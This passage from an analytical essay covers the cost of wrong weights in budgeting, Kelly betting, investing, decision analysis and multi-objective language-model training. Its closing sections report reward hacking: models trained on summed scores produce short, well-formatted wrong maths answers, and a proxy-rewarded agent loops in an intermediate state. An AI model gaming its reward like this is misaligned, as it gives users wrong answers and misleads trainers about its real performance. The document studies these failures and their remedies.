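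Armstrong first described the harmful case as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a commenter objected that the rewards in that case add up to 1.4, more than the compromise's 1.2. The revised explanation depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where neither function can gain unless the other loses. Only strong beliefs justify an extreme choice when the boundary bulges outwards, but a slight difference in probability can be enough when it is straight or curves inwards. With two single-good households, the boundary is a straight line at γ = 0 and bulges outwards at any higher γ.

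Flo, who summarised the post for the newsletter, feared that limited resources would put the candidates in conflict. Armstrong answered that people with limited resources still gain from trade, as most of the economy shows. He was more worried about directly opposed aims, such as creating as many flourishing lives as possible and minimising suffering above all else. The shopping model has no such opposition, because having more of a good never makes anyone in it worse off.

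### Amounts the agent cannot take away

Suppose a household holds an amount z_j of each good that the agent can add to but not sell, such as water from the household's own well. Let X_j be the amount the household would have if the agent spent its budget correctly. If z_j is at least m X_j for every good, with m between 0 and 1, the household has at least a fraction m of each X_j, however badly the agent spends.

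Under any of these utility functions, multiplying every amount by m is equivalent to multiplying all the household's resources by m, as long as it starts with no more of any good than it would choose. The loss is therefore at most 1 − m of those resources, whatever γ is and however many goods the agent forgets. With the logarithm, a more precise limit is

1 − Π (z_j / X_j)^(w_j),

where Π means the product over all the goods. Each protected amount then counts according to its true share, so a thin supply of one minor good does little damage to the guarantee.

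The actual loss is often far below the limit, because the agent still buys the goods it knows about. The table shows the loss when the agent forgets one of ten equal goods, each with the same protected amount. Losses are fractions of the household's total resources, including the protected goods.

| Protected amount, relative to the best amount | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
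| None | 10.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 30.7% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 13.5% | 45.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 13.9% |

A token supply of a good is enough only when γ is about 1 or less. At γ = 4, a household with a tenth of the optimal amount is only as well off as if it had little more than a fifth of its resources and allocated them optimally. Goods with no substitutes therefore need a generous reserve.

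A spending floor can do the same for listed goods, but a protected amount also covers goods nobody listed. The guarantee fails if the agent can reduce the supply indirectly, for example by buying from a factory that pollutes the groundwater feeding a household's well. Stored food protects the household only until it is eaten.

Protection can also lead even a log-linear agent to skip a good whose weight is too low, because the first purchase is worth less when the household already has some of the good. If a tenth of the proper amount of each of the ten goods is protected, a log-linear agent stops buying a good once its estimated weight is more than 11 times too low. The household then loses 13.5%, the same as if the agent had forgotten the good.

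## What betting, investing and decision analysis show about wrong weights

In John Kelly's 1956 analysis of gambling, wrong beliefs do the same damage as wrong weights in the household's budget. His gambler bets on one race after another and carries all winnings forward. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) explains that Kelly saw that a gambler who maximises expected wealth will eventually lose everything, because this means staking everything on the most favourable bet every time. He proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, and their average is the long-run growth rate.

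Suppose exactly one horse wins each race and the gambler spreads all their wealth across the field. Horse i wins with true probability q_i and pays r_i for each unit staked on it. The gambler believes the probability is b_i and stakes that fraction of wealth on it. The growth rate is then

Σ q_i log(r_i b_i) = Σ q_i log r_i + Σ q_i log q_i − D(q‖b).

Only the last term depends on the bets. The gambler does best by betting a fraction of wealth on each outcome equal to its true probability, whatever the payouts, just as a log-linear household chooses its budget shares whatever the prices. Betting on wrong beliefs reduces the growth rate by exactly the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those beliefs.

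| Household's budget | Gambler's wealth |
|---|---|
| Good | Horse that might win |
| True share | True probability of winning |
| Proxy share | Believed probability, and fraction staked |
| Units per unit of money (1 / price) | Payout per unit staked |
| Amount bought | Wealth if that horse wins |
| Utility divided by total weight | Growth per round |
| Budget-equivalent loss | Fraction of wealth forgone per round |

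For example, suppose three horses have true chances of winning of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the gambler believes the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The divergence is 0.047, which is equivalent to losing 4.6% of wealth per round. A household that made this error in its weekly shopping would lose 4.6% of each week's budget. The gambler's losses compound, so after 20 races the gambler would typically have 39% of the wealth they would have had with correct beliefs.

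If the payouts are fair according to some market probabilities m_i, so that r_i = 1/m_i, Stiffelman shows that growth becomes

D(q‖m) − D(q‖b).

The gambler makes money only by being closer to the truth than the market. If the market gives each of the three horses one chance in three, its divergence from the true probabilities is 0.069, and the gambler still gains about 2.1% per race despite the error in the gambler's own probabilities. Reversing the sign of this growth rate gives Neth's actual proxy loss per unit of total weight. The market's probabilities correspond to the starting budget, because betting in those proportions returns the amount staked whichever horse wins.

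### What a gambler can learn and a shopping agent can't

Someone who watches enough races will learn from the results roughly how often each horse wins. An agent that does a household's weekly shopping may not learn how much the household values soap, because it sees what it bought but not the utility that followed.

A gambler can compare two sets of beliefs without knowing the true probabilities. Stiffelman points out that the payout and entropy terms are the same for every strategy tested on the same past results. If one strategy's growth rate was 0.05 per round higher than another's, its divergence from the truth was about 0.05 lower. A reliable comparison can take many rounds, though. With the three horses, the difference in log wealth between the right and wrong beliefs averages 0.047 per race with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the average takes about 200 races to reach two standard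 errors.

Gamblers who learn the odds as they bet also lose surprisingly little. The information theorist Tom Cover designed a "universal portfolio" that, over a long enough period, grows at the same rate as the best fixed split chosen in hindsight. A bet with two outcomes shows why this is possible. Under Laplace's rule, a gambler adds one to the number of times each outcome has occurred and splits the stakes in proportion to the results. Over n rounds with k wins, the fractions staked on the outcomes that occurred multiply to 1 / ((n + 1) × N), where N is the number of possible sequences with k wins. A fixed split can't achieve a product above 1/N, because it gives all N sequences the same product and those products can't add up to more than 1. The learner therefore ends with at least 1/(n + 1) of the wealth of someone who knew the final frequencies from the start.

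After 1,000 rounds, this limits the loss from ignorance to 0.0069 per round. After 100 rounds the limit is 0.046, which is more than many favourable bets earn. A shopping agent gets a similar guarantee only if it has an equivalent of the races, such as the household's requests in the earlier soap example.

The household's logarithm is an assumption about its tastes, while the gambler's comes from reinvesting. The economist Paul Samuelson nevertheless regarded the gambler's logarithm as an arbitrary and too cautious utility function. Stiffelman thinks Cover's work refutes this, because Cover proved that maximising expected log wealth gives the highest long-run wealth and also does well in head-to-head competition over short periods. But those theorems are about wealth, so someone who would accept slower growth in exchange for smaller swings in wealth isn't making a mathematical mistake. For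 them, a loss of growth is not the same as a loss of utility.

### Betting too much

A single bet with cash held back fits the same formula. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it. Staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Betting all of it at double-or-nothing payouts, with (1 + f)/2 on winning and (1 − f)/2 on losing, gives the same results, because holding back cash is equivalent to splitting it equally between the two outcomes.

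The best split puts 60% on winning and 40% on losing, which means staking 20% of wealth.

| Stake | Implied split, win and lose | Growth per round | 100 units after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 55 and 45 | 0.0150 | 450 |
| 20% | 60 and 40 | 0.0201 | 749 |
| 30% | 65 and 35 | 0.0147 | 437 |
| 40% | 70 and 30 | −0.0024 | 78 |
| 60% | 80 and 20 | −0.0845 | 0.02 |
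| 100% | 100 and 0 | −∞ | 0 |

A gambler who stakes 40% of their wealth each round slowly goes broke, even though the bet is favourable. Average wealth across all possible runs rises by 8% per round and would exceed 200,000 after 100 rounds, but a few very lucky runs account for nearly all of it.

In the terms of the shopping model, this gambler has under-weighted losing, which has a true share of 40% but gets only 30% of the money. This leaves 60 units after a loss instead of the optimal 80. The extra wealth after a win adds 0.092 to growth, and the shortage after a loss subtracts 0.115. Staking nothing over-weights losing by ten points, which reduces growth slightly less than under-weighting it by ten because of the share asymmetry described earlier. Staking everything gives the losing outcome no weight.

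For even odds and a winning probability q, the best stake is 2q − 1. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, finds that missing it by a small amount ε reduces growth in proportion to ε². The coefficient he prints, 1/(4q(1 − q)), is twice too large, because it is the full second derivative and a Taylor expansion uses half of it. The loss is

ε² / (8q(1 − q)).

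For a 60% chance and an error of 10 points, this gives 0.0052. The table's exact figures are 0.0051 for staking too little and 0.0054 for staking too much.

Stakes of 10% and 30% therefore give almost the same growth, but their risks are very different. After 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes 10% has a 6% chance of being behind. Staking 20% raises that chance to 18%, and staking 30% raises it to 30%. Meister makes the related general point that an error in the stake changes average growth only to second order, but changes the chance of falling short of a target to first order.

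### Fractional Kelly

Many gamblers use fractional Kelly, staking only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. This practice has an exact interpretation in terms of belief, though it can also look like timidity.

Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens and costs m, so that m is the market's probability. Meister's formula for the best fraction of wealth to spend on it, given a belief b above m, simplifies to

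f = (b − m) / (1 − m).

The Kelly stake f is linear in the gambler's belief b and is zero when b equals the market's probability m, so replacing b with the mixture λb + (1 − λ)m multiplies f by λ. A gambler who stakes half the Kelly amount therefore bets the same as a full Kelly gambler whose belief is halfway between their own and the market's. The mixture is also the right belief for someone who thinks their own figure is correct with probability λ and the market's with probability 1 − λ.

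At even odds, a gambler who believes the chance of winning is 70% would stake 40% of their wealth at full Kelly and 20% at half Kelly. If 70% is right, half Kelly gives up about a quarter of the growth, 0.061 per round against 0.082. If the true chance is 60%, half Kelly gives the highest growth possible, while full Kelly produces the small decline shown in the table. If the true chance is 50%, as the market implied, the gambler loses 0.020 per round at half Kelly and 0.087 at full Kelly.

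In the shopping model, this means moving in a straight line from the starting budget towards the proxy's optimum and stopping a fraction λ of the way. The household's starting budget is a less reliable anchor than a market price, because nobody has lost money by getting the budget wrong.

How much a market price deserves to count as a belief is itself disputed. Meister argues that prices can be far from the average belief of the people trading, even when all of them are Kelly gamblers. His calculation balances the money spent on the two sides of the market. But each contract on an event needs a matching contract against it, and the two cost different amounts, so the numbers of contracts are what must balance. A trader with wealth W and belief b wants W(b − m) / (m(1 − m)) contracts, counting contracts against the event as negative. Setting the total to zero gives

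m = Σ W b / Σ W,

which is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Among Kelly gamblers, then, the gap he describes disappears. His other reason for doubting prices is sound: traders who aren't Kelly gamblers, or who use a contract to offset risks elsewhere, will push the price away from what they believe.

### Investing with estimated returns

An investor faces a harder version of the problem, because several assets can pay at once and their true average returns are unknown. The utility lost by estimating those returns can be derived from the logarithm in a few steps.

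Suppose an asset earns an average of μ per year more than cash, with a standard deviation of σ. Over a short period in which it returns R, an investor with a fraction f of wealth in it adds log(1 + fR) to log wealth, or roughly fR − f²R²/2. The growth added per year is therefore about

fμ − f²σ²/2.

This is highest at f = μ/σ², where it equals μ²/(2σ²). If the investor uses an estimate μ̂ instead, substituting f = μ̂/σ² gives a loss of

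(μ̂ − μ)² / (2σ²).

An average taken over T years of returns has an error variance of σ²/T, so the expected loss is 1/(2T) a year, however volatile the asset is. Using daily returns instead of yearly ones doesn't reduce this loss, because more frequent figures improve the estimate of the volatility but not of the average.

An asset with an average return of 6% above cash and a standard deviation of 20% can add at most 0.045 a year to growth. An investor with 20 years of data loses an average of 0.025 a year to estimation error, more than half of that gain. For N assets and T years of data, the expected loss is N/(2T) a year, even if the assets move together, provided the investor knows how they do so. With ten assets and 20 years of data, the expected loss is 0.25 a year. If the best combination of the ten has an average return above cash equal to half its standard deviation, it can add at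 most 0.125 a year. The investor would then do better to hold cash, and would need 40 years of data to break even.

Equal division reduces the problem because the investor has only one number to estimate. Suppose ten uncorrelated assets have the same volatility, and their ratios of average return to standard deviation have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across the assets. With perfect knowledge the investor could add 0.50 a year. Estimating every average separately from 20 years of data loses 0.25 of that. Treating the assets as identical and estimating a single ratio for all ten loses 0.075, of which 0.05 comes from ignoring real differences and 0.025 from error in the common estimate. Separate estimates do better only with more than 90 years of data. As in the earlier comparison, the choice depends on how large the noise is relative to the true differences, and here the noise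 comes from having too little history.

The arithmetic assumes that the investor knows the volatilities and that the averages never change, which makes the separate estimates look better than they would in practice. But it also makes them look worse by assuming that the investor borrows as heavily as the face-value estimates sometimes imply, which few investors would do. A rule against borrowing would limit the losses.

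Stiffelman suggests a different shortcut: divide wealth according to each asset's probability of having the highest return in the group. He proves that growth falls short of the optimum by at most the entropy of those probabilities, because the investor always ends with at least what the stake in the winning asset grows to, and no portfolio can do better than holding only the winner. But if ten assets are equally likely to win, the rule is an equal split and the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 per period. The bound then allows the investor to end each period with only a tenth of the best attainable wealth. It is informative only when one asset wins most of the time.

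### Choosing between options with rough weights

Decision analysts also ask people for weights, usually to choose between a few fixed options such as job candidates or airport sites. In standard multiattribute analysis, they score each option on several attributes, multiply the scores by the weights and add the results. This total is linear in the scores, whereas log-linear utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of amounts. The difference greatly affects how much a wrong weight reduces utility.

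Suppose the scores on k attributes are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out. Two sets of weights, w and v, then produce total scores with a correlation of

ρ = Σ w_j v_j / √(Σ w_j² × Σ v_j²).

Picking the option with the highest total under v gives, on average, a fraction ρ of the improvement over a random pick that the true weights would have given. The table applies this result to true weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and also shows the loss when a log-linear household uses the same numbers to divide its budget.

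| Weights used | Gain kept when choosing an option | Budget-equivalent loss, log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 (correct) | 100% | 0% |
| 52, 27, 15, 6 (from ranks) | 98% | 3.5% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 91% | 10.1% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 (reversed) | 67% | 36.6% |
| 40, 30, 20, 0 | 98% | 100% |

Equal weights achieve nine tenths of the gain. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum, because a wide range of weights leads to choices of similar quality. The results in both columns change fairly little until the last row, where omitting the least important attribute hardly matters when choosing an option but is disastrous for the household. The additive results therefore don't show that it is safe to omit an attribute when dividing a budget.

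The second row uses rank order centroid weights, which need only the order of importance. They are the average of all sets of weights that agree with that order. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three formulas that turn a ranking into weights. It found that all three were "surprisingly efficacious" at picking the best option and that the centroid formula was the most accurate.

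For a log-linear household, the centroid has a stronger justification. If every set of true shares consistent with the ranking is equally likely, their average minimises the expected divergence, by the theorem on averages used earlier. With four goods and no information, an equal split has an average D of 0.303, equivalent to losing 26.1% of the budget. Centroid weights based on the household's ranking reduce this to 0.064, or 6.2%. Ranking the four goods, which most people can do in a few seconds, therefore removes nearly four fifths of the expected loss.

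When an option's score is the weighted sum of its attributes, knowing the order of the weights can be enough to pick the best option. Suppose candidate A has the first and third most important qualities and candidate B has the second and third. A has one quality to B's none after the first, and they are level after the second and third. A therefore scores at least as high as B under any weights with that ranking. This condition, in which one option's count never falls behind the other's, is called cumulative dominance. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) uses it to study why simple rules do well when an option either has each attribute or lacks it. One such rule goes through the attributes in order of importance and drops any option that lacks an attribute another remaining option has. A ranking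 can't settle how a household should divide its budget in the same way, because more accurate weights always allow a slightly better division.

These results are less reassuring when the options involve trade-offs. If the true weights on two attributes are 70 and 30, equal weights keep 93% of the gain when the scores are uncorrelated. They keep 97% when the correlation is 0.5, because options that are good on one attribute then tend to be good on the other, but only 50% when it is −0.9. Dividing a fixed budget is the extreme case. Flat maxima are therefore most relevant when a shopping agent compares brands of similar price, some of which are simply better than others, and least relevant when it divides a budget between food and heating.

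### The errors people make when they state weights

The model of noisy estimates assumed that errors were independent and that overestimates were as likely as underestimates. Psychologists who ask people for weights find errors that don't fit this model.

*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews evidence that people usually adjust the weight on an attribute too little when the amount at stake changes. If the possible cost of a contraceptive ranges from nothing to $2,000 a year instead of $1,000, cost should count about twice as much relative to the risk of pregnancy. But people seem to rely on a general sense that health matters more than money, without asking how much of each is at stake. In one experiment on job offers, doubling the range of holiday days had no effect on the weight people gave to holidays when they simply rated importance.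 *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights* (Fischer, 1995) found that people adjusted more, though still too little, when they compared the swing from worst to best on each attribute or said how much of one attribute they would trade for another.

Baron describes a New Zealand survey relevant to an agent that asks a household what it wants. One group rated the total value of government services such as pensions, universities and the symphony orchestra, and another rated their value per dollar spent. Both groups' ratings correlated equally with total spending on each service (0.55), although there is no reason to expect larger programmes to give more value per dollar. Ratings of what an extra dollar would achieve were also almost the same as ratings of the whole service.

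Suppose an agent asks a log-linear household for the value of an extra unit of money spent on each good, but the household answers with each good's overall importance. The agent treats these answers as marginal utilities and multiplies each by current spending to recover the weights. If the household already spends correctly, with one third on A and two thirds on B, the agent gets weights in the ratio 1 to 4 and raises B's share to 80%. The resulting loss of utility is equivalent to losing 4.8% of the household's budget.

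Another common bias is to set weights too close together. Baron suggests that people may start from equal weights and adjust too little, and he notes that splitting an attribute in two usually raises its total weight. Someone weighting a shopping list with one line for food and six for cleaning products will therefore tend to give cleaning too much weight.

This complicates the case for shrinkage, because the household may have done some of the shrinking already. Suppose the logarithm of a stated weight is θ times the logarithm of the true weight, plus noise, with θ below 1. Repeating the earlier calculation of the posterior mean, the agent should raise each stated weight to the power

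θη² / (θ²η² + σ²).

With η = 1, θ = 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.3, the power is 1.47, so the agent should spread the weights further apart. At σ = 1 it is 0.4, and the agent should still pull them together. An agent that knows only that people's weights are unreliable can't tell which to do. It also needs to know how they are unreliable, and one way to find out is to compare stated weights with the trade-offs the household makes when it shops for itself. That check is imperfect, because weights inferred from overall judgements are usually more spread out than stated ones, and Baron thinks the overall judgements may neglect minor attributes.

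### Over-weighting a proxy

The experiment closest to the subject of proxies is in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987). A proxy attribute is an indirect measure of what someone cares about, as emissions are of illness. Each participant gave two sets of preferences among pollution-control policies. The policies in the first set differed in cost and in the amount of illness that pollution caused, and those in the second differed in cost and emissions. The first set of preferences, combined with the link between emissions and illness, implies how much weight emissions should get in the second.

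Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than that. The researchers describe the bias as large, and in a simulated policy decision it caused a substantial loss of expected utility.

They then compared three explanations, which they called the best guess, worst case and relative importance models. The relative importance model fitted the answers best by a wide margin. On this account, people draw on a general attitude about how important pollution is compared with cost, rather than working out what a change in emissions would do to illness and what that is worth in money.

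An invented example shows how this inflates a weight. Suppose the possible policies lead to anywhere from 0 to 1,000 cases of illness, and someone gives this range a weight of 60 against 40 for cost. Cutting emissions from their highest level to their lowest would, on average, reduce illness from 700 cases to 300, because illness has other causes too. That is 40% of the range, so emissions should have a weight of 24 against 40 for cost. Giving emissions the full 60 overstates their weight by a factor of 2.5. If these weights were budget shares for a log-linear household, the mistake would cost 9.8% of the budget. The actual experiment was about choices between policies, so its loss needn't be close to this figure.

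In the shopping model, the errors in the weights arise between the household and the agent. The pollution study involved no agent. Its participants stated their own preferences, and almost everyone's answers were already biased in the same direction, so averaging many people's answers would not remove the bias.

Proxies may have another advantage over the things they stand for. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, 2024) suggests that people respond more strongly to differences shown as numbers, because numbers are easy to compare. For example, a report may give emissions in tonnes but describe the illnesses they cause only in words.

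One remedy is to separate the question of how much each objective matters from the question of how the attributes affect it. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* simulated decision makers who first predicted how the available attributes would affect their objectives and then weighted the objectives. They made smaller errors than those who weighted the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and few objectives. A household could tell its agent how much it values clean clothes and warm rooms, and let the agent work out the weights on detergent and gas. The agent may well know more about detergent than the household does, but it would need a model of how goods produce these results, and errors in that model would cause errors in the weights.

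In a review of biases in decision and risk analysis, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt similarly advise against using proxy attributes or asking directly for importance, and recommend checking the weights by asking about trade-offs and prices. They also report that people find it hard to list everything they care about and often leave out objectives that matter to them. In simulations they cite, such omissions did more harm when there were more objectives and when more of them were missing. They suggest prompting people with categories and continuing to ask for more objectives. This would help a log-linear household far more than refining the weights, because a single forgotten good can ruin such a household.

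## Weighted objectives in language-model training

Developers who train a language model towards several goals at once also have to choose weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores new responses. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. A response may get separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for giving the right answer and using the right format. The usual training signal is a fixed weighted sum,

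R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k,

where r_i is the score on objective i and w_i is its weight.

In a sum, an extra point on an objective adds the same amount whatever the current score. With equal weights, a response that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gets the same total as one that scores 5 on both, and a response that scores 10 and 1 beats them both. Log-linear utility with equal weights ranks the balanced response well ahead, at 3.22, against 2.20 for the 9 and 1 response and 2.30 for the 10 and 1 response. A sum is the linear case of the power family discussed earlier, so maximising it can leave one objective very low even when the weights are correct.

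### Curved combinations of scores

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) change the scores before adding them. They base the change on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe plausible utility functions. Under these conditions, all of which the logarithm meets, marginal utility is always positive but falls as the amount grows. It approaches zero as the amount grows without limit, and infinity as the amount approaches zero.

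Their transformation depends on a threshold τ, the lowest acceptable score:

- A score r above τ becomes U(r − τ + 1), where U is the earlier power utility, shifted so that U(1) = 0.
- A score at or below τ becomes β(r − τ).

The best settings they found were γ = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0. With these, positive scores become log(r + 1) and negative scores double. The slope therefore stays at 2 at the low end, where the Inada conditions require it to grow without limit.

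Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was trained on the helpfulness score plus the transformed harmlessness score. The baseline was the same model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. A larger model compared pairs of responses, one from each version. It rated 55% of the pairs equally harmless and preferred the transformed version in 75% of the rest, which is about 34% of all pairs, against 11% for the baseline. The two versions were nearly equal in helpfulness.

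The logarithm contributed little to this result. Without it, the new version won 65% of the decided harmlessness comparisons instead of 75%, but 60% of those on helpfulness instead of 52%. Removing the doubled penalty had a much larger effect. The model then often avoided answering and won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons, which is odd, because a lighter penalty for harm should leave it freer to help. The study tested the form of the combination, not the effect of wrong weights. It also had no baseline that gave harmlessness a larger weight in the sum, so the improvement may come from the extra weight on low scores rather than from the curve.

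Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, use a Cobb-Douglas function directly. They train a model to maximise

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. U gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to response length and 0.3 to keeping the reasoning short. L gives 0.4 to answer quality and 0.2 each to length, correct format and the quality of a table of payoffs that the model writes before answering. The logarithm of W is log-linear utility with two equally weighted "goods". They are unusual goods, because a better answer increases both.

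One baseline was the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an equally weighted sum of U and L. The table compares the two versions by √(UL), which Zhu and colleagues report, and by the average of U and L, calculated from their figures.

| Test questions | √(UL), trained on sum | √(UL), trained on √(UL) | Average, trained on sum | Average, trained on √(UL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.426 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
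| Writing | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.701 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Safety | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

As expected, the model trained on √(UL) does better by that measure. It also has the higher average on all four sets of questions, even though the other model was trained to maximise the average. If both models had reached the maximum of their own objectives, the other model's average would be at least as high on the training questions. The curved objective therefore seems to have made training more successful, which is a different benefit from choosing a better balance between user and model. Human raters gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, but they compared it only with the original model and a version trained on example answers, so their ratings don't show whether the square root works better than the sum.

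Zhu and colleagues varied the weights inside U and L by 0.1 but kept U and L equally weighted. The share of responses reaching a frontier of good outcomes, their measure of success, stayed between 52.1% and 59.0%, compared with 58.2% for the chosen weights. This looks like the flat maximum of the log-linear model, but the noise is too large to confirm it. Two settings of the user weights appear twice in the results under different labels, and the repeats differ by 2.1 and 2.9 percentage points.

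The most general of the three approaches is in Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*. They combine scores with a weighted p-norm,

r = (Σ α_i r_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the weights α_i add up to 1. This ranks outcomes in the same way as the earlier power utility with γ = 1 − p. It gives a weighted sum at p = 1, approaches a Cobb-Douglas function as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity.

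Their method replaces the curved objective with a series of weighted sums. They set a target for the combined score and find the nearest set of average scores that meets it. The direction from the current averages to that point gives the weights for the sum. After improving the model on that sum, they calculate a new direction and repeat. The shopping model shows why this can work. Near the best split, an extra unit of good j is worth c_j / x_j, so if a sum uses those marginal utilities as weights, small changes that raise the sum also raise utility. A sum with fixed weights could often reach the same outcome, but choosing the weights would require knowing that outcome in advance.

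Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B with p = 0.5 and compared it with two baselines that use fixed sums. They measured how far each method ended from the target, so a smaller distance is better. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, the method's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for the baselines. With weights of 10% and 90%, it was 0.229, compared with 0.971 and 0.808. For harmlessness and humour, the method was almost level with the better baseline in three of five weightings, and slightly behind it in one of those three. In a separate test of raising the lowest score, the method beat a rival on one pair of objectives and lost on the other, where its lowest score was 1.097 and the rival's was 1.146.

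The weights varied across these experiments, but the target always used the same weights as the training, so the training weights were never wrong. Xiong and Singh also propose learning the weights by asking people which objective differs most between two responses. They prove that the resulting error shrinks with more data, but their experiments take the weights as given.

Applying the curve to each response can also give a different result from applying it to the average scores. Suppose half of a model's responses score 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the other half score 0 and 1. Xiong and Singh's approach would treat this as balanced because both averages are 0.5, while GTAlign's would give every response zero.

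### Reward hacking caused by the sum

Adding scores can mislead training even when every score is valid. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with equal weights on three scores from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. A response that satisfies all three gets 3 points, but a short, well-formatted wrong answer still gets 2. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the average accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

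Yuan and colleagues trace this to what they call profile aliasing and shortcut lock-in. Aliasing means that different kinds of response get the same total, such as a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right one. Lock-in occurs because format and length are easier to learn than mathematics. Short wrong answers become common, and the model then produces too few correct answers to learn from.

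The training algorithm, GRPO, makes this worse. Here it generates eight responses to each question and rewards those whose total score is above the group's average. If all eight answers are wrong, accuracy doesn't affect which ones are rewarded, whatever its weight. An objective's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much its score varies within the group.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each objective's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

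- Shortfall: softplus(5(m − μ_i)), where μ_i is the objective's recent average score and m is the mean of these averages across objectives.
- Volatility: 1 + σ_i / μ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of the score.
- Progress: softplus(−5Δ_i), where Δ_i is the latest change in the average.

Here softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth function that stays positive and rises with z. Suppose accuracy averages 0.10 while format and length both average 0.95. If the other two factors are equal across objectives, accuracy gets a weight of 2.61 and the others get 0.20 each. A short wrong answer then gets 0.39 points instead of 2. Like the logarithm, the rule gives an objective more weight when its score is low.

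The table shows average test results, from 0 to 100, for Qwen3-4B on three sets of maths problems. DRBO is an earlier method that also adapts the weights. The version used here favours scores that are improving quickly.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Half the fixed weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
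| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model worse at mathematics. AMRP corrected this, but its mean score is lower than that of every other trained version. Whether AMRP is an improvement depends on the true weights. If format and length matter equally, AMRP beats equal fixed weights on a weighted sum only when accuracy has more than 51% of the total weight. If the true objective is log-linear in these averages, the threshold is 38%. Most people who want a maths problem solved would probably give accuracy more weight than that.

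Putting half the fixed weight on accuracy improved all three scores, including the two that lost weight, so the equal-weights version had not maximised even its own objective. The shopping agent always reaches the maximum of its proxy, so a wrong weight affects only which maximum it reaches. In this experiment, the weights also affected whether training got stuck before reaching a maximum. The training algorithm mattered too. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO.

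The test of other fixed weights covered only one ratio. With half the weight on accuracy, a short, well-formatted wrong answer still ties with a correct answer that fails on format and length. A larger weight on accuracy would break the tie, and testing one would have shown how much of AMRP's advantage comes from changing the weights over time.

AMRP also helped when the model had to answer questions and cite sources. The mean of correctness and citation quality rose from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen and from 59.2 to 75.6 for a Llama model. The gains were only about half a point when the objectives were helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, so training on the fixed sum was unlikely to leave one of them unimproved.

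### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

In the shopping model, small errors in the weights reduce utility only slightly, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case where a small misplaced reward leads to the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. It must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal. From the goal it returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can leave. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

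Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. On the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns 105/102, or 1.03. The agent therefore stays forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

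The error is small only relative to M. It changes the sign of the intermediate state's reward, whereas the shopping model's errors multiply positive weights and never turn a bad into a good. The example also has no diminishing returns, so the thousandth step in the intermediate state is worth as much to the agent as the first. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this environment, but they expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding step is easy to repeat.

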